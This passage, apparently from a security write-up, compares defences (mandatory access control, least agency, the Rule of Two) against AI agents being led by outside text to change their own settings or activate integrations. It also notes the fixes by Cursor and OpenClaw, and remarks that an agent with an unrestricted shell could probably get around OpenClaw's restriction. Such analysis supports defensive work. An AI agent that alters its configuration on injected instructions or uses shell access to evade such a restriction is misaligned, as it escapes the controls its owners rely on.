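| Mandatory access control | Covered by a rule against settings changes that outside text causes | Covered by the same rule | Labels and rules to maintain; some legitimate setup blocked |
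| Least agency | Covered, if a person approves the change before it takes effect | Covered, if the owner activates the integration | Less automation |
| Rule of Two | Requires supervision, which has to come before the file is saved | Requires supervision, which has to come before the integration works | Supervision, or an agent that can do less |

The vendors' fixes were closest to the first row and to least agency. Cursor added an approval step, and OpenClaw restricted its configuration tool. An agent with an unrestricted shell could probably get around OpenClaw's restriction.
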